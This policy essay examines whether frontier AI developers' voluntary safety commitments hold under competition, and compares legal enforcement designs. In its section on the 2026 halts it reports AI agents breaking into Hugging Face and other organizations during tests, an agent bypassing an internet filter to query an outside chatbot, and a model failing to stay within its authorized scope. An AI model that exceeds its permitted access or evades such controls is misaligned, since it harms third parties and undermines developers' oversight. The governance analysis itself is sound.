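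Askell and colleagues warn that modeling competition as a one-time game makes the problem look harder than it is, since real companies interact repeatedly and can reward or punish one another. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but concede that it may bring none, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer.

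### What investors can demand

A company that fell behind could keep its own pace if it could fund itself. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside capital. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and in March 2025 announced a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group.

Investors in both rounds set conditions on OpenAI's structure. The 2024 investors could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. The 2025 round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The restructuring of October 2025 gave the investors part of what they wanted by removing the cap on their returns, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI had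 abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

SoftBank's condition comes closer to a binding rule than OpenAI's safety framework does. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had restructured, failure could have cost it up to $20 billion, and it could not change the terms alone. Although SoftBank used the condition to protect its returns, the case shows that private outsiders can bind a frontier developer, at least on a matter as easy to verify as its legal form.

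Funders can influence a company without holding votes. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when it helped to reverse Altman's dismissal. It later gained a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while continuing to supply computing power. Court filings that became public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or observer. Formal limits like these protect the board from a hostile vote, but a supplier can still offer its chips to someone else, and the board still knows that the company will soon need to raise money again.

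### Whether only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier

Some safety advocates argue that even a safety-minded frontier developer must behave like any other profit-maximizer. They reason that a developer must stay at the frontier to understand the most capable models and attract the people who build them, which takes sums that only large technology companies and major investors can provide. Those funders will not commit billions to a company that might withhold a finished product for altruistic reasons. If a developer won't put profit first, the money and staff will go to one that will. On this view, developers will abandon a charter or safety framework once it becomes expensive to follow.

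Defenders of self-governance reply that real markets put less pressure on companies. Large companies often fail to maximize profit, whether through error, habit, or a position secure enough to let managers act on their values. If all the leading developers employ people who worry about AI, none has to compete with a company where nobody does. Some companies also keep costly voluntary promises, such as those on carbon emissions, without losing their markets. Racing toward a valuable goal can also make a company more careful, since a serious accident along the way could drive away investors and staff and bring in regulators.

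The defenders' best evidence was that OpenAI had raised billions while capping its investors' returns, and that Anthropic had done so as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI has since removed its cap, which weakens the first example. Anthropic is still a public benefit corporation, but that form leaves directors much room to favour profit, so it doesn't show that investors will accept a large loss of profit. The delays and restricted releases that Rost credits to the leading developers are better evidence, because they show that a developer can sometimes move more slowly than it could and still survive. It is unknown how much delay or restriction funders would tolerate. The claim that *only* profit-maximizers survive is probably too strong, but a safeguard can fail at a company that is still far from maximizing profit in every respect.

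### Where the pressure is weakest

Competition damages safeguards least where an unsafe product would cost the developer itself money. One way it can lose money is through damage to its reputation. A company that abandons a public safety promise looks untrustworthy to customers and regulators, and it may face claims that it misled investors. But reputation protects a clear promise better than a vague one, because few outsiders would notice if the developer cut a test from four weeks to two.

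Liability can make a company pay for harm to strangers, which its customers have little reason to do. But as Askell and colleagues note, a company may give too little weight to losses larger than it can pay. For example, a company worth $300 billion might face a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $300 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million would be worth the cost to society but not to the company, even if the courts worked perfectly.

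Customers pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and keeps its records private, and research on making models more predictable helps provide that. But the bank gains little from safeguards that stop another user from designing a pathogen, and it may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

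## What developers did with their own safety promises, 2023 to 2026

The second premise is that the people under commercial pressure also control a company's safeguards. If that is true, companies should keep their safety promises until doing so hurts the business, then weaken them. Developers have made enough public promises since 2023 to test this prediction, although most have been easy to keep.

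### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the files of learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them.

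Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for every indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple scored lowest, with 4. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten.

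A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that it had. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. This could partly explain the worst result, in which eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. With eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7 percent, the average cannot exceed 21 percent, so only the lower figure is plausible.

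The high scores are also hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got their points by default. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they would probably have advertised anyway. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 decisions, compared with about half expected by chance. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

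The scores therefore measure disclosure better than restraint, and they cannot show what companies would have done without the commitments. Few of the 30 indicators required a company to give up a product or a lead over its rivals, so a high score is weak evidence that a company would keep its promises under pressure.

### The Seoul pledge

Sixteen companies promised more at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined them later. Each pledged to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that they also pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

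Twelve companies have published a safety framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test when the pledge fell due in February 2025 and found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of it.

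A published framework may still commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a field this young, and they graded the documents rather than the companies' conduct. But they calculate that a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 54 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from measures that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

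Stelling and colleagues also compared the old and new versions of two frameworks that companies revised during the study. In February 2025 xAI had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" show outside experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also began allowing itself to justify a release on the grounds that the model added little to the risk competitors had already created. Neither company clearly explained these changes. A company might tighten its practice while simplifying its public text, but outsiders have no way to know. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks.

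By July 2026 the leading companies had weakened the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or withdrawn promises to pause on their own near a danger threshold, which its reviewers called "moving goalposts". The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Their grades therefore reflect a particular outlook, but anyone can check the changes in wording against the published frameworks.

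### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. The company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI.

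A footnote in the 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer, including an ordinary competitor, that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards while urging the US government to act.

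Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main changes, as Williams and Freund describe them, were these:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the next level's safeguards are not ready, subject to the escape clause | No pledge to pause |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended to the whole industry |
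| Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse (ASL-3) | In force | Still in force, whatever competitors do |
| Models that automate AI research | Anthropic must argue that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Anthropic must pursue its own published goals; the argument becomes an industry recommendation |
| Public risk assessment | Reports on individual models | Adds a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers riskier internal models |
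| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific goals that do not bind Anthropic |

Anthropic also now begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Under its old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard that it could adopt at comparable cost.

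Anthropic's main reason was a collective-action problem. It argued that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, while less careful developers took the lead. Anthropic was describing itself as the cautious company in the two-company game. Its second reason was that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would require it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. A company that does its own measuring can avoid breaking a rule by deciding that the rule does not yet apply.

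Later revisions did not all loosen the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. But the policy had reached version 3.4 by July, and frequent revisions make it harder for outsiders to know which promise they are relying on.

### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's verdict

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a long defence of it the day it appeared. He had helped METR devise such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, so he was judging his own work and his employer's. His central claim is that nobody designed these policies mainly to produce a voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, to try out measures that lawmakers could later require, and to help people agree on what the risks are.

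Karnofsky thinks the old policy did the first of these well when its target was hard but reachable. Anthropic had to make its models resist "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, in this case with chemical and biological weapons. This required work from researchers, product engineers and the staff who handle customers' complaints and requests for exemptions. Many of them had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without a written policy to settle the matter.

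He thought the higher levels had the opposite effect. They seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, possibly within two years, and he saw no way to achieve that without pausing for years or slowing down almost as much. He also doubts that such a pause would help, because some developers close behind would treat it as an opportunity and Anthropic would look alarmist in the present political climate. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in some future circumstances but doesn't want the company to commit to one in advance.

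Critics replied that a pledge was never a commitment if the company could withdraw it before having to act on it. Some said Anthropic employees had presented the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky accepts that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral promise. That concession matters because much of a voluntary pledge's force comes from outsiders believing they can hold the company to it.

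Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first and became more positive. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Deploying a model in breach of the pledge would have attracted intense public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable and then justified going ahead would not have the same effect. They were less troubled than others because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

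They compare three courses open to Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge, paused when the pledge required it, and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly and published more about its models. They prefer the third course, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, as Anthropic reasoned, the company should push harder for regulation than it did at the time. Karnofsky had written that "sufficient regulation isn’t looking likely".

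It is difficult to determine whether competitive pressure or experience drove the revision, because either would have led Anthropic to drop the same requirements. Protection against a hostile state was unworkable mainly because it would have slowed the company so much, and a company yielding to competition would also drop requirements that were about to slow it down. There is no sign that investors demanded the change. The second premise does not depend on such a demand, because it concerns who could rewrite the rule, and Anthropic rewrote it before it had to pause.

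### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The second version of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception, and Google DeepMind's revised framework also takes competitors' models into account. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a dangerous scenario, so a model no more capable than a rival's may not trigger it.

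There is a reasonable case for these clauses. If anyone can already get a dangerous capability from one company, a second company that withholds it loses customers and protects few people. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful developers when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

The least careful company then sets the standard for the rest. Suppose five developers have similar models, and each judges that its own release would add little risk because the other four models are already available. All five can be right about their own release while the total danger is far higher than any of them would have accepted at the start. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how much it can weaken its safeguards, but it can still weaken them most of the way to the rival's level. The clause also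 forbids any change that meaningfully raises overall risk, but that condition is easier to meet once a rival has already raised the risk.

Such clauses let a company weaken a safeguard in response to competition. A company that uses one is still following its own rule, so a count of broken promises would miss the weaker protection.

### The halts of 2026

Developers have also stopped work they could have continued. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

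Both companies then halted part of their work. OpenAI detailed its August halts in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The main accounts of September's events are the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

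| Company | What it halted | Timing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, described on 31 August | New Claude models on 1 and 22 September |
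| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Announced by 25 September | To resume once OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September | Shelved |

It is unclear how much these halts cost the companies. The August halts and Anthropic's were short, and both companies released models soon afterwards. OpenAI's September halt was broader, but as of 7 October it was too early to know how long it would last or how much the lost launch would cost. Investors showed no obvious alarm. Bloomberg reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

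A company might stop work because its own rules require it, an incident has become public, it fears legislation, or continuing would be bad for business. OpenAI's rules explain part of what it did in August. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which its framework required a halt. Lehane later wrote that OpenAI had previously slowed or stopped work on systems when the risk was unacceptable. Publicity and business concerns may also have contributed. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and another could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. Fear of legislation is harder to connect with the August halts because the Senate inquiry into the break-in opened only in September.

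Reports conflict on why OpenAI halted work in September. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's account that an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. If that was the reason, OpenAI stopped a wide range of work over an event that outsiders might never have noticed, which suggests that its own rules or judgement prompted the halt. The Associated Press instead linked the halt to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours earlier, so on this account public exposure mattered more. Politics may also have mattered, since a company that hopes to shape a law has reason to look careful to legislators. OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules on 9 September, and it signed a voluntary White House accord on the 29th.

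OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Commercial prudence explains this decision better than public exposure does, because OpenAI found the problem itself before release, few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own test results, which is the kind of decision a safety framework is meant to produce.

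Anthropic's pause pledge cannot explain its halt, because the company had dropped the pledge six months earlier. Version 3.0 of the policy had also removed its references to cyber operations. Anthropic may have acted under other internal rules, but its own models' break-ins and the attention on Hugging Face are more obvious reasons. The case supports Karnofsky's view that a company can stop without having promised to, and it suggests that a promise may not be what makes a company stop.

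These halts refute the claim that competition always prevents developers from stopping. They don't show which motive was decisive, because caution, reputation and customers' interests mostly favored the same decision. A harder test would be a danger that the company discovered privately, that its customers didn't care about, and that it could remove only by letting a rival overtake it. If a developer has passed that test, outsiders may not know.

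The halts weaken the second premise less, because OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop and for how long. OpenAI's September halt was to end once the company was confident in the new safeguards, and no one else had to agree.

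## How law binds a company: coverage, detection, penalties and the power to stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to end their 2026 halts. A law can take that decision away from a company and its rivals at the same time, which is the third premise of the case against self-governance. The two-company game shows why covering both companies matters.

In that game, a company earned 8 by proceeding while its rival held back and 6 if both held back, so breaking ranks was worth 2. Suppose a law imposes an expected penalty of 2.5 on any company that proceeds:

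| | Second company holds back | Second company proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| First company holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 5.5 |
| First company proceeds | 5.5, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Under the law, each company does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Both then get 6, so engineers and investors have no richer rival to move to. A charter of the same strength restrained only the company that adopted it, which got 2 while its rival got 8.

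If the penalty is between 1 and 2, the likely result is that one company proceeds and pays it while the other holds back. At 1.5, a company that proceeds against a cautious rival gets 6.5, more than the 6 it would get by also holding back. But if both proceed, each gets 1.5, less than the 2 either would get by holding back instead.

The law deters a company only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain from breaking it. Legislators can raise the chance of detection through audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, or raise the loss through larger fines. They can also reduce the gain by letting an official take the product off the market.

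### Fines compared with the gain from a breach

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $65 billion, about the run rate that Reuters, citing one source, reported for Anthropic in August 2026. Its published safety framework requires a test that would take another month. A month's revenue is about $5.4 billion, so if skipping the test and releasing early earned the developer an extra 5 percent of that, it would gain about $270 million.

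The table compares that gain with the highest fines in several laws and one bill. The state figures come from the statutes, as printed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* for California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) for New York's RAISE Act. The European figure is the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act. The federal figures come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July.

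| Rule | Status | Maximum fine | Most a single 30-day breach could cost this developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offender |
| EU AI Act | In force | 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.95 billion, if last year's turnover was also $65 billion |
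| FRONTIER Act, reporting and audit duties | Bill | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, operating without registration | Bill | $10,000 a day | $300,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | Bill | $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately | $300 million |

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which the developer takes in about every eight minutes. Even if the state caught every breach, the fine would not deter the early release, which gains the developer about $270 million, unless a court counted the skipped test as some 270 separate violations. The FRONTIER Act counts violations by the day, which brings the total fine to $30 million, about a ninth of the gain. The European fine deters the release if the chance of detection is above about 14 percent. At 20 percent, the expected loss is $390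 million.

The European fine is weaker against a company that is growing fast, because it depends on the previous year's turnover. If this developer earned only a quarter as much last year, the maximum fine falls to about $490 million, and the chance of detection has to exceed 55 percent.

The 5 percent is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the cost of serving the extra customers and the value of customers who stay for years. But the gain would have to be several hundred times smaller before a $1 million fine mattered. The higher maximums that California and New York started with would not have changed this result. California cut its maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's original text, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million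 for later ones.

Both states' fines look more sensible for other breaches, such as failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden false statement or failing to report an incident. A frontier developer saves little by skipping a report, so a $1 million fine is probably enough to make it file. The same fine is far too small to make a developer obey the framework when doing so would delay a valuable product.

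The deterrence condition also assumes that a company weighs only expected gains and losses. Many companies obey laws whose fines they could easily afford, because their lawyers insist on it or because large customers will not buy from a lawbreaker. A small fine can therefore deter more than its expected value suggests. But defenders of voluntary commitments can likewise argue that concern for reputation makes companies keep their promises, so advocates of law who rely on this argument lose much of the contrast between a law and a promise.

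### Orders to stop

Legislators setting a fine have to guess how much a breach will be worth to a company, often years ahead and in a fast-growing market. An order to withdraw a product removes the gain, whatever its size. One week off the market would cost the developer with $65 billion in annual revenue about $1.25 billion, more than 1,200 times California's maximum fine. Breaches of an order are also easier to detect, because anyone can see whether a withdrawn model is still serving customers.

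The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too close. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Only the federal district court in Washington could review a final order, which would stay in effect during review unless the court suspended it.

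The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the suspended model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. If the invented developer defied the order for a month, fines of $10 million a day would total $300 million, only slightly more than it would gain. A court injunction and prison are stronger deterrents. The judge must grant the injunction once the government shows a breach. Anyone who wilfully violates the order would face up to ten years in prison, which executives cannot pass on to shareholders as they can a company's fine.

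The bill is much weaker when there is no imminent danger. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, a private body that assesses whether their safeguards are adequate. If it found them inadequate, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the organization would give an opinion on that response. The bill sets fines for refusing access or failing to file these documents, but not for failing to fix the safeguards. The Commerce Department could, however, require corrections by regulation.

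An order cannot recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers. Officials can also see a public release far more easily than a company's internal use of a model, which may do the most to speed up AI research. A mistaken order could keep a useful model from hospitals or network defenders for months. The two-stage process reduces that risk but gives the company time to contest an order, and some harm may occur before the dispute is settled.

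### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In June 2026 both companies published plans for federal law, and they disagreed about whether government should be able to stop a release. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted their release "blocked or reversed" if they failed high safety standards, though his company's detailed plan is more tentative.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that developers test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would publish the results, report on their overall risk at least every six months, and regularly engage an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models and unredacted reports. Fines would scale with worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

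Anthropic proposed a set of options for giving an agency the power to block models. The agency could act if required reports or evaluations were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. This is looser than aviation licensing because a developer could release a model without official permission, and the agency would step in afterwards if it found a violation.

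Anthropic also listed ways to keep such an agency from abusing its power. One is to let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. That protects a developer from a hostile official, but it also prevents the agency from acting on a danger that the developer and its evaluator both missed. Another is to require the agency to go to court for its remedies, with a faster procedure for imminent dangers.

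Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* called these ideas far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The first claim was soon out of date, because by late July the FRONTIER Act contained a power to suspend a model. The accusation is harder to dismiss, because the invented developer could afford compliance more easily than a challenger a tenth of its size.

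OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests models by agreement with developers, would conduct the evaluation. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also asked for annual outside audits and "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules, without specifying a dollar amount.

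The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test their models. If five developers each planned to release a model in the same month and CAISI had the staff to test only two, the other three could be released untested. OpenAI partly anticipated this problem, because it wanted CAISI to gain staff and expertise before the requirement took effect. But Congress could later underfund the agency, and the requirement would then stop binding developers in practice, even though it remained law.

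There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's design. A new agency will make mistakes, and they will do less harm if it can only advise than if it can block a release. If a developer released a model despite a published federal warning, the warning would be powerful evidence against it in any later lawsuit, and OpenAI wanted to preserve liability for severe harms. Federal agencies could not use unevaluated systems on their devices, which adds a modest commercial penalty. But the plan would let each company decide on its own releases, even though OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company.

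The companies also differed on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. OpenAI wanted its federal framework to replace state rules on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as rigorous as its own strongest proposals, and only for the functions that Congress took over.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Penalties and orders work only on developers the law covers. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it conceded that the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations might miss some powerful models.

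*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should regulate large developers as companies, identified for example by their yearly spending on AI research. Its main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model released in September 2024, which could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The model would almost certainly have fallen below the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that month. Such models improve when they have more computing power to "think" about each question, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

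Measuring the computing power used in training is also becoming harder. A developer may use one model to write practice material for the next, or restart a failed run from halfway, and legislators have to decide whether to count the computing power involved. States may decide differently, and a company can arrange its training to stay just under the legal threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers do not come from any single model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a thief who steals a training method. A law that applies to the whole company can cover these dangers.

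Company-based coverage could miss a small firm that copies or modifies a large developer's model and creates the same danger while spending far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier systems to remain very expensive, which would limit this problem at the frontier. They would also keep some rules for models and uses.

Current rules mostly combine the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act applies its fuller duties to a developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory with no product, and so no revenue, would escape those duties however much it spent. Anthropic's proposal would avoid this gap by covering companies with either high revenue or high spending. It would also set the computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Act's.

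Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act would grow over time, because the responsible official could raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with a tenth of today's computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

### Registration

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University and Askell's co-author on the 2019 cooperation paper, starts from how little governments know about advanced AI models. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she describes a national registry she proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A developer would have to register its most advanced models before offering them in the country. It would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data it had used, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's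 abilities and risks. It would not have to meet any safety standard. The first threshold would be set just above the largest model of the day because that was the limit of officials' knowledge, whether or not models above it were dangerous.

Hadfield would enforce registration through customers, by penalizing businesses that buy an unregistered model. Employers already face similar penalties for failing to check that a new worker may legally work. Thousands of buyers would then do much of the checking, and foreign developers would have to register to sell in the country. Suspending a registration would work as an "off-switch", since buyers would have to stop using the model. Their software might check the model's registration each time it sent a request.

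Hadfield's scheme handles detection and penalties better than a small fine does. The FRONTIER Act also requires large developers to register, but it doesn't cover buyers, and it fines an unregistered developer $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The developer that earns $65 billion a year makes that much in half an hour. Under Hadfield's scheme, it would risk losing its business customers.

Registration alone does not make a model safe. A developer could honestly disclose a serious danger and keep selling the model until an official suspended it. Hadfield leaves the standards until the government knows enough to write them. She also acknowledges that some design questions are unsettled, including whether a business that downloads a model and runs it internally should have to keep checking the model's registration.

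### The designs under the four conditions

The table applies the four conditions to each design. Company-based coverage has no row because lawmakers could combine it with any of the others.

| Design | Covers the dangerous conduct | Outsiders can detect a breach | A breach costs more than it gains | The company cannot rewrite the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Mainly reporting; release only through the company's own framework | A missing report, yes; a misleading one, seldom | For paperwork, probably; for an early release, no | The duty to publish, yes; the framework, no |
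| Independent audit | Whatever standard the auditor applies | Yes, with full access and an independent auditor | Depends on the fine | Only if someone else sets the standard |
| Government testing without a veto (OpenAI) | Testing, but not the decision to release | Yes, if the evaluator has enough staff | Unclear; OpenAI names no fine | Yes |
| Agency that can block (Anthropic) | Four kinds of catastrophic risk | Depends on the evaluators | Yes, if the agency uses its powers | Yes |
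| Emergency orders (FRONTIER Act) | Imminent catastrophic risk only | A public release, yes; internal use, less easily | Yes | Yes |
| Registration (Hadfield) | Selling an undeclared model | Yes, through buyers | Yes, through loss of the market | Yes |
| Liability | Harm that a court traces to the developer | Usually only after the harm | Only up to what the company can pay | Yes |

Disclosure is the most common design for frontier AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that US state bills and foreign rules repeatedly call for a safety framework, its publication and a risk assessment. Disclosure does less than the other designs to stop a dangerous release, but they depend on the information it produces, because an agency can hardly justify an order against a model it knows nothing about.

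Liability could in principle cover the widest range of harms without lawmakers having to foresee each one. But New York's statute, as published by the State Senate, gives injured people no right to sue over a violation and preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. A victim would have to rely on ordinary law, under which nobody has yet settled how much care a frontier developer owes to strangers.

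## Federal attempts to regulate frontier AI in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Members of Congress have proposed most of these designs since 2023, but by early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of them. Two presidents issued executive orders on AI, and the only order that placed a legal duty on frontier developers lasted less than fifteen months. If binding federal law cannot be passed, the claim that only law can bind developers has little practical use, even if true. It therefore matters why each attempt failed.

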